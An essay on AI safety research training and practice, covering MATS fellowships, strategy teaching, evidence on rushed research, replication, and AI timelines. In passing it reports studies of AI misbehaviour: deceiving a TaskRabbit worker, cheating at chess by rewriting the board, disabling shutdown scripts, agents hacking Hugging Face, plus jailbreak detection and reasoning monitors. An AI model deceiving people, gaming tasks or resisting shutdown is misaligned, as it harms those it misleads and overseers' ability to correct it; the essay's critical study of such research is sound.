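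MATS has also tried to assess applicants' reasoning before they arrive. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes a question on MATS's 2026 application form that asked people to rank AI risks. MATS scored the answers by how closely they matched a reference ranking. Of the applicants who scored in the top fifth, mentors later ranked 15.1 percent, compared with 3.8 percent of those in the bottom fifth. MATS calls this a theory-of-change score, but applicants can do well on it by knowing what people in the field tend to believe. It doesn't test whether they can explain why one risk is more serious than another, or decide what to do about it.

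### Teaching strategy

One remedy is to teach fellows how to choose a project. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, addressed to MATS under its earlier name, asked for many more seminars on research strategy and the philosophy of science. It argued that fellows have only a few months to learn what university students can pick up from their supervisors over several years. MATS's staff replied that the programme already taught fellows to identify threats and work backwards from them, and had run several workshops on research strategy.

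In the winter of 2023–24, MATS went further and held seven weekly discussions on questions such as how hard alignment is, how to prioritise research, and which government measures would reduce the risk. Fellows were expected to attend unless they opted out. The median fellow attended four. Afterwards, 51 percent said they would have preferred fewer discussions, and another 6 percent wanted many fewer.

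Someone who designs AI safety courses has heard that fellows resisted the strategy curriculum because they were finally at MATS and wanted to do the research they had come for. This account is second-hand, and Rocket and colleagues report other complaints. One fellow said the reading and discussion took about half a day, which became much harder to spare as deadlines approached, and wanted more of the sessions at the start. Another found the discussions basic, and many wanted better facilitators. So some fellows may have objected to these sessions rather than to strategy in general.

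MATS made the discussions voluntary so that they wouldn't take up the time of people who got nothing out of them. That makes sense for a fellow who has read about the subject for years, but those who have thought least about strategy may also be the least likely to sign up. MATS's staff say that later workshops and reading groups on strategy have generally attracted less interest than its seminars with guest speakers.

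It might be better to teach strategy before fellows settle on a project, when they can still use it. However, applicants choose a stream, and so to some extent an agenda, months before they arrive. By the first week, a fellow on an interpretability stream can still choose between interpretability projects, but it is rather late for her to decide that she should work on policy.

### Joining in order to learn

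Newcomers need to know the field to choose a good project, but some of them join a fellowship to learn about the field. Reading helps only partly, because a student can read ten papers on testing AI models and still not know which results AI companies ignored, or that a widely cited method is very hard to use.

Rocket and colleagues asked fellows to rate themselves out of 10 at the start and end of the winter programme. Average ratings rose by 1.93 points for knowledge of other organisations' research, 1.53 for technical skill, 1.35 for ability to steer their own research, and 1.25 for theory of change. This fits the idea that people gain context by joining, though the smallest gain was in theory of change, which critics care about most. The ratings are hard to interpret, because a fellow who learns how confusing the problem is might reasonably give herself a lower score than before.

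Mentors rated fellows' theory of change 7.0 on average, close to their ratings for other abilities. In later cohorts, MATS found that the separate ratings mostly reflected one overall impression of the fellow's ability. A mentor who likes a fellow's code may therefore rate the fellow's theory of change highly without thinking much about it.

How much someone learns by joining also depends on what they would have done otherwise. When MATS asked fellows what they would have done that winter without the programme, 24 percent said independent alignment research without a mentor, 21 percent said a technology job outside alignment, and 13 percent said classes. A software engineer who would have spent the winter improving an online shop almost certainly learned more about AI risk at MATS. The benefit is less clear for someone who would have spent the winter reading and thinking about alignment full-time.

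The median fellow got about two hours of her mentor's attention a week, or perhaps 20 hours in total, to learn how an experienced researcher thinks. If she spends all of that time on bugs and figures, she'll finish her paper but learn little about why it should be written. She could use some of the time to ask why her mentor chose this agenda, what would make them give it up, and which other agendas they think are better. Fellows can also learn this from each other and from MATS staff. One fellow said their research manager had encouraged them to think about theory of change and the reasons for their project.

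### Does everyone need to be a strategist?

Some people think it is fine if many fellows never learn to choose their own projects. A researcher who had found strategy demotivating suggested that the field should have room for people who don't want to think about the big picture, and for outsiders who don't know all the arguments but can see that building superintelligence is probably a bad idea. These people could let others decide what they work on. The researcher worried that an organisation could then gradually change its aims without its staff noticing, and had no solution.

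The designer of AI safety courses agreed that not everyone has to be a strategist, but wanted more people to be good at strategy. AI safety has no settled methods yet, and a few people probably account for most of the field's impact. The designer expected people with good strategic judgement to be strongly overrepresented among those few.

How much strategy a fellow needs depends on the job she takes next. The open letter's author accepted that junior researchers on a team with a clear agenda don't have to decide its strategy, but independent researchers and founders do. An engineer who joins a team at Google DeepMind can rely on her manager's choice of problem and ask for the reasons behind it. A founder has nobody to ask, and if she chooses badly, her employees will be working on the wrong problem too.

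MATS trains people for both kinds of job. By its count, 10 percent of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active, and it has added a track for founders and field-builders. Fellows on that track have the most to gain from strategy training. For the others, it might be enough to know the case for their own agenda and the best objections to it, so they notice if that case no longer holds.

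A division of labour also needs enough strategists, and a fellowship may not produce them without trying to. Large AI companies hire many researchers who can run experiments, so a fellowship that wants its fellows to get jobs has a strong incentive to train them for that work. Strategists have fewer jobs to apply for, and their skill at deciding what an organisation should do is harder to test for.

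### Getting to work, or finding the right programme

Most applicants don't get into a competitive fellowship, and people give them different advice. One person who spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships recommends that others in the same position stop and instead identify the risk they most want to reduce and the one to three measures that might reduce it most, find out who is already working on those, and offer specific help for free. This advice combines backchaining with moving fast. The person had first spent about two months reading and concluded that an international agreement on red lines for AI was the most promising measure.

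The advantage is that a volunteer chooses the cause before the institution, so she doesn't have to fit her interests to whatever mentors are offering. But the first step is the hardest. One reader said they got stuck there because the whole thing seemed too overwhelming to have a preference. Another, after a long time comparing scenarios and measures, suggested that at least some people should list their top five and roll dice to pick one.

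Few people can afford to work for free for long, a caveat included in the advice, and several readers warned people with dependents or debts against leaving a job or a degree. Volunteering is also riskier in some areas than in others. Somebody can delete a beginner's bad code from a safety project, but a beginner who lobbies a politician badly may damage relationships that others need.

A different proposal, from September 2026, would keep applicants in the system and match them to programmes by readiness. Its author collected rejection letters from more than 20 organisations and found that almost all advised people to reapply. The author thinks this is poor advice for many applicants. Some only just missed out, some need more training, and others should apply for a different kind of work.

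The proposal therefore arranges programmes in a grid. One axis separates technical research, policy, and general work such as operations and communications. The other has four levels: things anyone can start this week, introductory courses, first research projects with a mentor, and the most competitive fellowships. SPAR and LASR Labs are on the third level, and MATS and the Anthropic Fellows programme are on the fourth. Organisations could then refer applicants to programmes that suit them better. The author filled in the grid with the help of an AI model and admits that the placements are partly guesswork. One reader objected to SPAR sharing a box with a full-time, paid fellowship.

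A grid like this could get more people to take an introductory course before they do research, which is roughly what critics of haste want. But it sorts people by whether they are ready for a programme, and a person can be ready for MATS without being able to tell a useful project from a useless one. She could also pass through all four levels by doing her assigned work well. The volunteer has to judge what is worth doing much earlier and with less help, and she may well get it wrong.

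### What the outcome figures can show

MATS reported in August 2026 that it had 631 alumni and that 75 percent of those who finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. An earlier MATS announcement put the share at about 80 percent. These figures show that fellows often stay in the field, but not that MATS is the reason or that their work is useful.

Some of the older figures are also less certain than they look. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) surveyed the roughly 157 people from the first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 percent) answered. About 56 of those 72 (78 percent) were working on alignment. The true share for all 157 could be as low as 36 percent, if none of those who didn't answer were working on alignment, or as high as 90 percent, if all of them were.

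In the 2024 alumni survey, 10 percent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 8 percent said it had made their publication much better. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 alumni credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The published list of benefits doesn't include better judgement about what to work on. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond, and that respondents' views about what caused their success aren't a controlled estimate.

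The evidence lacks a comparison group. MATS picks talented people who want to work on AI safety, and many of them would have entered the field anyway. If 75 out of 100 fellows end up in the field, and 60 out of 100 equally good applicants do so without MATS, the programme has added only 15 people. Economists have had the same problem measuring the effect of selective colleges, whose graduates tend to do well. *Elite Schools and Opting In* (Ge, Isaac and Miller, 2018) took account of how students had been selected and found that, for men, the apparent benefit of a more selective college disappeared.

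In two years, MATS could roughly compare what its summer 2026 fellows are doing with what the 63 or so applicants on that summer's waiting list are doing. MATS found that application data explained at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows, so selection involves a good deal of luck, and the applicants on the waiting list were probably not much worse than those who got in. Some people on the waiting list will have joined other fellowships, so the comparison would mostly show whether MATS is better than the alternatives.

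Even a perfect comparison of jobs and papers wouldn't show whether fellows choose projects before they know enough. To find out, MATS could ask both groups what they would work on next and why, once before the programme and again a year after it. Graders who don't know who attended could then assess the answers. They would still disagree about which projects are good, but they could tell whether someone had their own reasons for choosing a project.

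## What evidence is there that haste lowers the quality of work?

The evidence comes from a few episodes within AI safety and from better studies of biologists, company founders and doctors. Nobody has run an experiment in which some AI safety researchers had to hurry and others didn't. Much of the evidence is about execution, such as whether people in a hurry skip checks, and less is about targeting, which worries the critics of haste more.

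### The rush into sparse autoencoders

The best-documented case in AI safety is the work of Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind on sparse autoencoders. A language model's activity at any point inside it is a list of thousands of numbers, and people can rarely interpret a single number on its own. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of patterns, called latents, without being told what to look for, and rebuilds each list by adding together a few of them. Researchers hoped that each latent would correspond to a concept, so that they could read off what a model was representing.

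Many interpretability researchers took up sparse autoencoders after Anthropic published promising results in October 2023. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to make them work on larger models and to do more basic science on them. Researchers judged a new version mainly by how accurately it rebuilt a model's activity from a given number of latents. For example, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, presented a design that did better than the usual ones by this measure.

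Far fewer people checked whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler techniques at anything practical. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found a few promising results in earlier work, but each came from a single example, the comparisons varied in rigor, and hardly anyone had reported a failure.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team, then tested the technique on a task that other people cared about, detecting when a user wants a model's help with something harmful. Users can disguise such requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Harmless requests can also look alarming, as when someone pastes in a violent text and asks for a word count. The team expected sparse autoencoders to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less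 likely to pick up on accidental features of the training examples.

They compared it with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in machine learning. A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different sources and included new jailbreaks.

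The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means it rated every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that used a single latent couldn't separate harmful from harmless prompts even in the training set. With about 20 latents, it could separate those and similar prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. One problem was that the autoencoder lost relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activity instead of the original, its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05.

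The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing that some of the harmless training prompts were questions while all the harmful ones were instructions, so a detector could have done well just by looking for question marks. The team fixed this before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also uncover flaws like this. They had posted more encouraging results a few months earlier, and *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes the later ones as "substantially more negative".

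Smith and colleagues' team deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders and moved on to other subjects, such as models deliberately trained to deceive. The team suspected that the field had put too much effort into sparse autoencoders, but kept using them for exploratory work.

### Was haste to blame?

The team doesn't seem to have been careless. It also had a theory of change, which was that a readable version of a model's activity would make most other interpretability work easier. But it hadn't tested whether a better reconstruction score made the tool more useful. Linear probes take little compute to train, so the team could probably have made a crude comparison with them many months earlier.

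An earlier test might not have been conclusive. If a less developed autoencoder had done worse than a linear probe in early 2024, researchers could reasonably have said that the technique needed more work. Even after their own test, Smith and colleagues found it hard to tell which flaws could be fixed, and one failure might only have meant that they had chosen an unsuitable task. They changed course because other groups had also got poor results on other tasks, such as making a model forget something or steering its behaviour.

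More planning wouldn't have helped much either. The researchers had thought about where sparse autoencoders should have an advantage, and their argument was sensible, but the experiment went against it. In hindsight, they weren't sure that even a perfect autoencoder would have performed better than the alternatives. So the case mostly supports testing the doubtful link in a theory of change early, which someone who likes to move fast may do sooner than someone who likes to plan.

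Haste might better explain why so many other teams started working on the technique before anyone knew whether it was useful. Some may have been deferring to well-known laboratories and others may have had good reasons of their own, but nobody has asked them systematically.

### Lessons from apes

A second case is research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want it to have. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, which itself studies dangerous behaviour in AI models.

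Washoe, a chimpanzee and the most famous of the apes, learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Her trainers collected impressive moments like this, but they didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to talk with his own chimpanzee, Nim. He later documented all of Nim's interactions with his trainers and found that they were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated demands for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew.

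Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in research on scheming. People often repeat that GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. They seldom add that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In another study, models answered dangerous questions wrongly after researchers told them to, which may only show that models follow instructions.

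A third study reported that models cheat at chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74 percent of games, which is convincing evidence of cheating. But the study also counted as cheating some unexpected moves that may just have been bad moves.

To test whether models resist being shut down, researchers have told a model both to finish a set of tasks and to let itself be shut down before it could finish them. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model contradictory instructions about something harmless, such as which dessert to recommend, to see whether it wavers in the same way. Nanda's team made a related check with a Gemini model that had disabled a shutdown script. They read its written reasoning, suspected that it was confused about which instruction came first, and told it that shutting down took priority. The model then complied every time. Another group found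 that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so confusion doesn't explain every case. The check by Nanda's team was simple enough that a team in a hurry could have run it.

Some of the weak evidence comes from a decision to publish quickly. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, thought its observations about one of Anthropic's models were timely, so it published them with a warning that the analysis was less rigorous than in its papers. This seems reasonable, but other people can cite the findings without the warning.

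Summerfield and colleagues mostly attribute the mistakes in research on AI scheming to causes other than haste. Researchers who expect dangerous AI soon may be inclined to see signs of it, many of them belong to the same close-knit community, and they haven't agreed on what would count as evidence of scheming. They could make the same mistakes with more time, as the researchers who tried to teach apes language did over many years.

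*Lessons from a Chimp* doesn't claim that all studies of scheming have these faults, and it praises researchers for sharing their code and data. Its warning about contrived scenarios has lost some of its force since AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But people still disagree about that attack. According to *zroe1's shortform*, a student's posts on the discussion site LessWrong, the main dispute is whether the AI was single-mindedly pursuing its assigned task or scheming towards some larger goal. Better-controlled experiments could have prepared people for that question.

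### Publishing without peer review

As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies of scheming they discussed had gone through formal peer review. Much AI safety research first appears in blog posts and online preprints. Review often takes months, and by then a company may have replaced the model that the researchers tested. Informal posts also suit results that wouldn't make a paper. Smith and colleagues posted their test of sparse autoencoders online because they didn't think it would fit into a paper, and other researchers could learn from the failure within weeks.

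Some researchers think peer review is unnecessary because authors can correct their papers online and readers can dispute them in the comments. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* argues that this only works if outsiders study a paper closely enough to find its faults and the authors are willing to fix them. An author of 50 papers can hardly respond to every criticism of each. The proposal also says that peer review is not enough.

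Peer review is better at catching poor execution than a poor choice of project. NeurIPS accepted the paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, and its reviewers could check whether the new autoencoder was more accurate. They would have needed a different kind of study to learn whether the added accuracy made it useful. Kantamneni and colleagues did such a study, which passed peer review at another leading conference.

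### Trying to replicate AI safety research

People can also check a finding after publication by repeating the work. zroe1, a student, complained that several well-received AI safety papers were hard to replicate, and said that one popular paper was "mostly false" and that its statistics looked good only because of a very specific way of testing. The student estimated that a junior researcher could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could check most of the important papers for about $200,000 a year.

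zroe1 criticized a popular paper but declined to name it, partly in case the criticism was mistaken, so readers couldn't judge how serious the problem was. One researcher replied that many AI safety papers don't replicate well and that some are worthless. Others offered money for replications.

*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a January 2026 proposal for a team that would systematically replicate AI safety research, is less pessimistic. It predicts that most replications will find that "everything works", with perhaps one or two tiny problems. It says that influential papers are rarely just wrong and more often leave something out, such as the fact that an effect occurs in only one family of models. The team would rebuild each experiment from the paper's description, then look for missing comparisons and for limitations that show up only in the code. It would prioritize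 papers that influence policy or that other research depends on.

One commenter wasn't convinced that this would save much effort, and asked for a recent paper whose errors had misled later researchers for longer than necessary. The proposal's author mentioned a Redwood Research study on training a model with examples designed to make it fail. Redwood had admitted that parts of the original write-up were misleading, so the study is a poor example of an error that needed an outside team to find it.

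In summer 2026, Second Look Research ran a fellowship to replicate AI safety experiments. Some of the original code was incomplete, some used different settings from those in the paper, and some wasn't public. These problems are typical of rushed work, though researchers with plenty of time can leave messy code too. At least one set of findings held up well. Google had studied whether a monitor can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning, and the results were similar for GPT-5.5, a much more capable model than those Google had tested. Second Look Research hasn't said what share of the papers it checked replicated, and because it chose which papers to check, that share wouldn't describe the whole field.

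### Races in structural biology

Stronger evidence that haste harms execution comes from structural biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists deposit their results in a public database, which records when they collected their data and how closely their protein model fits the data. Economists can therefore compare the quality of thousands of projects without relying on anyone's opinion.

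Hill and Stein estimated how much attention each protein would attract, using only facts available beforehand, such as the number of existing papers about it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of this ranking were 60 percent more likely than those at the 10th to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists finished the structures of the higher-ranked proteins more than two months sooner, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure down to about the bottom quarter.

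Important proteins might also be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked at a second group of scientists. Structural-genomics groups are publicly funded teams assigned to cover a wide variety of proteins, and they care less about publishing first. They published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. Quality fell more for important proteins among the competing scientists than in these groups, which would not happen if difficulty were the only cause. From this difference, Hill and Stein estimate that competition makes scientists finish the most promising structures over four months faster and lowers the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations.

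In a survey experiment across several fields, researchers who were told to imagine more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

Speed alone doesn't seem to lower quality. The structural-genomics groups took about seven months on average from collecting data to depositing a structure, while the others took about 20, and the faster groups' structures were slightly better. The faster groups had easier proteins and seldom stopped to write a paper, so the comparison isn't fair. But it suggests that scientists can work quickly without lowering their standards if they aren't afraid of losing a race.

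Other scientists eventually redid most of the poor structures, which cost more than doing them carefully the first time would have. Hill and Stein put the cost of redoing them at $2.3 to $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 for a typical structure.

The fear of losing was also exaggerated. In an earlier study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. They also surveyed 877 structural biologists, who guessed that they had a 27 percent chance of being beaten to a result, according to iSchools, an association of university information schools. In the main study, only 8 percent of structures outside the structural-genomics groups had been in a race.

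This evidence doesn't show that haste leads people to choose the wrong projects. In structural biology, scientists hurried most over the proteins that their colleagues most wanted to understand. Their work was worse, but they had chosen good projects by their field's standards.

### Teaching founders to test a theory

Experiments with company founders provide more evidence about targeting. In the first, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, researchers gave 116 Italian start-ups ten training sessions on getting customer feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. They also taught a randomly chosen half of the start-ups to think like scientists. These founders had to state a theory of why their business would work, derive predictions from it, and decide in advance how to test them.

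Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, combined this trial with three more in Milan, Turin and London, for a total of 759 firms. Founders who learned the scientific approach were more likely to give up on their idea. They were also more likely to make one or two radical changes to their business, such as selling to a different kind of customer, and less likely to make none or to keep changing. The training improved performance on average.

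Suppose a founder wants to sell meal kits to students. Without training, she might ask a few friends whether they like the idea and start cooking. With training, she might write down her assumption that students skip proper meals because shopping takes too long, then interview some students to test it. If she learns that they skip meals mostly because they lack money, she can change the product or drop it before she rents a kitchen.

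The first trial found that trained founders changed direction more often, while an earlier version of the larger study found that they did so less often. The final version found that they tended to change direction once or twice, rather than never or many times. This pattern can explain both earlier results, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the data. They also treat giving up as a good thing because it frees people to work on better ideas, but nobody knows how the abandoned companies would have done.

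These trials are the closest thing to a test of whether working out a theory of change leads to better projects. They suggest that it does, but they don't show that people should take longer to choose, because both groups had the same number of sessions and the scientific founders used them differently. Founders could also find out within months whether customers would pay, whereas somebody who works on the risks of superhuman AI may have nobody to ask. The lesson probably applies best to links in a theory of change that people can check soon, such as whether an AI company would use a new safety method.

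### COVID-19 drug trials

In early 2020, doctors had no proven drug for COVID-19 and good reason to hurry. Hospitals and universities around the world started thousands of trials. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed them and found that only about 5 percent of the trial arms (groups of patients given a particular treatment) were both randomised and large enough to give a clear answer.

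The size of a trial matters because most useful drugs help only some patients. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate from 26 to 23 percent. If 100 patients get the drug and 100 don't, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least as many will die in the group that got it, so doctors could learn almost nothing from the trial even if they ran it perfectly.

The British RECOVERY trial was also very fast. Its organisers at the University of Oxford enrolled their first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after drafting the protocol. By June, they could compare 2,104 patients assigned dexamethasone, a steroid, with 4,321 given only the usual care. Within 28 days, 22.9 percent of the first group and 25.7 percent of the second had died. The difference was much larger among patients on ventilators, where 29.3 percent died with dexamethasone and 41.4 percent without it. Patients who didn't need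 oxygen got no benefit. RECOVERY also found that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing, didn't save lives.

The organisers saved time on things they could do without. Hospital staff enrolled patients through a simple website and filled in short forms, and the trial tested several existing drugs at once. The organisers didn't save time on randomisation or the number of patients. They measured deaths, the outcome that mattered, instead of something easier to measure, such as the amount of virus in a patient's nose.

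So a project can be both fast and well targeted. The poor trials weren't necessarily more rushed than RECOVERY. Part of the problem was that so many teams ran their own trials instead of joining a large one. A hundred trials with 64 patients each need about as many patients as RECOVERY's dexamethasone comparison did, but each is too small to show whether a treatment works.

RECOVERY's organisers had advantages that AI safety researchers lack. Medical researchers had spent decades learning how to run trials, so the organisers already knew what a good design looked like and could settle on one in days. Britain's national health service had research staff in hospitals across the country, and the organisers could count deaths within a month. Researchers who want to prevent an AI catastrophe have no agreed design to copy and no similar outcome to count.

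AI safety researchers can still imitate parts of it. For instance, several teams that each plan to test a monitoring method on a different small set of examples could agree on one large set and a common comparison. They could prepare both before the next important model comes out, then test the model within days.

### What nobody has measured

No study has compared how long AI safety researchers spent choosing their projects with how useful the projects turned out to be. There are also no reliable figures on what share of AI safety papers replicate, or on whether hurried papers replicate less often. Surveys of fellows cover skills, jobs and publications, which don't settle either question.

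A fellowship could run a trial like the one with the Italian start-ups. All fellows would get twelve weeks, but a randomly chosen half would have to spend the first two testing the weakest link in their theory of change. The organisers could count how many people in each group dropped or changed their project, and ask an outside team to replicate the results without telling them which group each result came from. A year later, they could check whether any AI company or government had used the work. A third group could spend the first two weeks reading and planning without testing anything, which would show whether any benefit came from the test or just from the delay.

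## Do short timelines justify haste?

The best reason to hurry is that there may not be much time. Suppose a researcher needs three years to develop a way of catching deceptive AI systems, and the first system that could take control from people arrives in two. Her method will come too late, but one that was half as good and took six months might have helped.

Plans also go out of date when AI changes quickly. In early 2025, a writer on the EA Forum warned that there was a good chance "crunch time" was starting and that recent events had made many governance strategies obsolete. Some people had planned for another Democratic administration in the United States, but Donald Trump won the election. Others had counted on the United States leading China by about two years, which might have let it slow down and work on safety. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced OpenAI's new kind of reasoning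 model at far lower cost, and the writer put the gap at 3 to 12 months. The writer advised people to make sure they could explain how their work would help within the next few years, and to heavily discount plans that take longer.

Some of that advice may also be out of date. The writer recommended jobs at leading AI companies, partly because outsiders might soon lose access to the best models. A reader later replied that the past year had been evidence against many of these claims. The reader said that freely available models had come closer to the best ones, and that researchers outside the companies mostly seemed better placed to do research than those inside. Rapid change is a good reason to reconsider plans often, but also a reason not to make hard-to-reverse commitments based on recent news.

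### How fast is AI improving?

The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and it thinks most of the speed-up is probably due to AI helping with the research.

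The exact size of the speed-up is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The speed-up may also be limited to tasks that a computer can grade. But METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and it found nothing that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year.

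Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of AI progress takes a far larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If each used to account for half of the progress and only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work. In Cotra's simple model, methods that improve two to three times as fast therefore require four to nine times as much work from researchers. She raises this to about ten times because the easiest improvements are already gone. If the acceleration keeps feeding on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people,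 within a year.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but calls runaway progress "far from inevitable". The assessment counts against the view that extra research work is nearly useless without faster growth in computing power. A shortage of computing power could still prevent progress from becoming more than several times faster than it is today.

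Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment led many people to shorten their timelines and surprised METR's own team. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If people who follow AI this closely can be so far off about a single year, planning around one date would be unwise.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. This matters even to a researcher who has no opinion about when superintelligence will arrive. If that pace continues, she should expect AI to change about as much during a twelve-month project started today as it used to in two years.

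### Probability and leverage

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor question the assumption that someone who thinks AI will probably transform the world by the end of 2027 should work on projects that would help in that case. They consider three dates by which AI might do all AI research without human help: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. How much attention each date deserves depends on its probability and on what they call leverage, or how much good a given strategy would do if that date turned out to be right.

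MacAskill and Taylor accept two reasons people often give for thinking leverage is highest on short timelines: few others are preparing for them, and AI is more likely to take over if it arrives suddenly. But if AI takes longer, the people trying to make it safe will have more money, more colleagues and a better understanding of the problem. MacAskill and Taylor say the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, which would make it two to six times as large in eight years.

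They also asked how good the future would be if AI didn't take over. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a handful of people then seize power, or if a pandemic destroys civilisation. Each estimated the chances of avoiding several such failures and multiplied them. For 2027, Taylor gave 76 percent for avoiding extreme concentration of power, 97 percent for avoiding other catastrophes, 57 percent for people with good enough values having influence, and 50 percent for those people then avoiding further mistakes. The product is 0.21. Her results for 2035 and 2045 were 0.27 and 0.14. MacAskill's results for the same three years were about 0.04, 0.07 and 0.04.

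Taylor and MacAskill both think that preventing a takeover is worth most if AI arrives around 2035. Sudden progress makes it easier for a small group to seize power, while a long delay makes it more likely that China or another authoritarian country will lead. Taylor estimates that someone should focus on 2027 over 2035 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 29 percent more if AI arrives in 2027, and MacAskill estimates 54 percent more. Both comparisons assume that the two dates are equally likely.

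Suppose a researcher gives 2027 a 30 percent chance and 2035 a 70 percent chance. She can choose a quick project that would help only in the 2027 case or a slow one that would help only in the 2035 case. The quick project would reduce the risk twice as much, but preventing a takeover in 2035 would be worth 1.4 times as much, a figure about midway between the two estimates.

| Project | Chance that the date is right | Reduction in risk | Value of preventing a takeover | Expected value |
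|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, for 2027 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Slow, for 2035 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.98 |

The slow project is better, even though she could do twice as much about the risk in 2027. If METR's assessment persuades her to raise the chance of 2027 to 50 percent, the quick project is better, at 1.0 to 0.7. The two projects are about equal at 41 percent.

Few projects are useful only on one timeline, though. Suppose the quick project would also reduce the risk by half a unit in 2035. With the original 30 percent, that adds 0.49 and raises the quick project's value to 1.09, more than the slow project's. The writer who warned about crunch time similarly argued that work on short timelines comes first and often takes little away from later work, so it could be a top priority even for someone who gives short timelines only a 30 percent chance.

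The table also shows why a newcomer might not focus on the nearest date, even if it has become more likely. If she needs a year of training before she can do anything useful, she can do little to reduce the risk in the 2027 case. MacAskill and Taylor think short timelines are the best focus for experienced researchers and policy people who can start immediately. They think funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. They tentatively recommend still longer timelines for people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, since that work only matters if humanity survives.

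These recommendations rest on rough guesses. MacAskill and Taylor say that if they had made their estimates on a different day, they could easily have rated short timelines as the most valuable to focus on. Their more important point is that people can't conclude "I should work on what helps soon" from "AI will probably arrive soon" without asking what they could achieve under each timeline.

### Leaving unfinished research for AI

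Slow research may be worth doing even if people will never have time to finish it. According to *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, capable AI systems could complete research that people leave unfinished. This would matter most for subjects such as the mathematical theory of agents, which might take people decades to turn into something useful. Someone who has worked out which questions are confused and which look promising can give an AI system much better instructions than "solve alignment". Without that work, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

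This is a good argument, but it only works if there is a period when AI systems are good enough to do the research and people can still use the results. Somebody also has to ask for the research. One reader thought the leaders of AI companies would decide this, so researchers should try to convince them now that their subject is worth pursuing. Another replied that researchers could just use publicly available models, as they do today. The first reader answered that companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research. They also disagreed about whether alignment research would need that much computing power.

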